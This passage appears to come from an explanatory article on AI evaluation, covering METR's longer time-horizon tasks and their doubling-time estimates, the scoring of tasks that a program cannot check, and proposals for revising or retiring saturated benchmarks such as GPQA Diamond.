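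METR responded with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was seven months.

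The new tasks make it possible to measure stronger models again, but they make the scale depend more on estimated human times, because paying several people to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the leading models would need only about seven months to reach the longest tasks in a set that extends to four times the current best horizon.

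The update also includes work that a program can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but their scores depend on human judgement, so they are slower to produce and harder to repeat than the results of a test program.

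### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers plan before release to revise, expand or retire a test once the best models are statistically tied. They also want leaderboards to show confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores. Such rules matter most for benchmarks with legal or regulatory uses, because regulators often can't update a fixed list of tests as quickly as the tests become outdated.

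A tie alone seems too weak a reason to retire a benchmark, since GPQA Diamond would have met that condition before its top scores rose by about another 9 points. It would be better to first compare the models item by item, which can reveal differences that a leaderboard misses, and to audit the items that the best models still fail. If most of those items are faulty, the models have reached the real ceiling and the benchmark can no longer rank them, but if the items are sound, it is worth keeping for the next generation of models.

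Anyone who replaces a benchmark should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so the two histories can be joined. This gets harder with time. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available.
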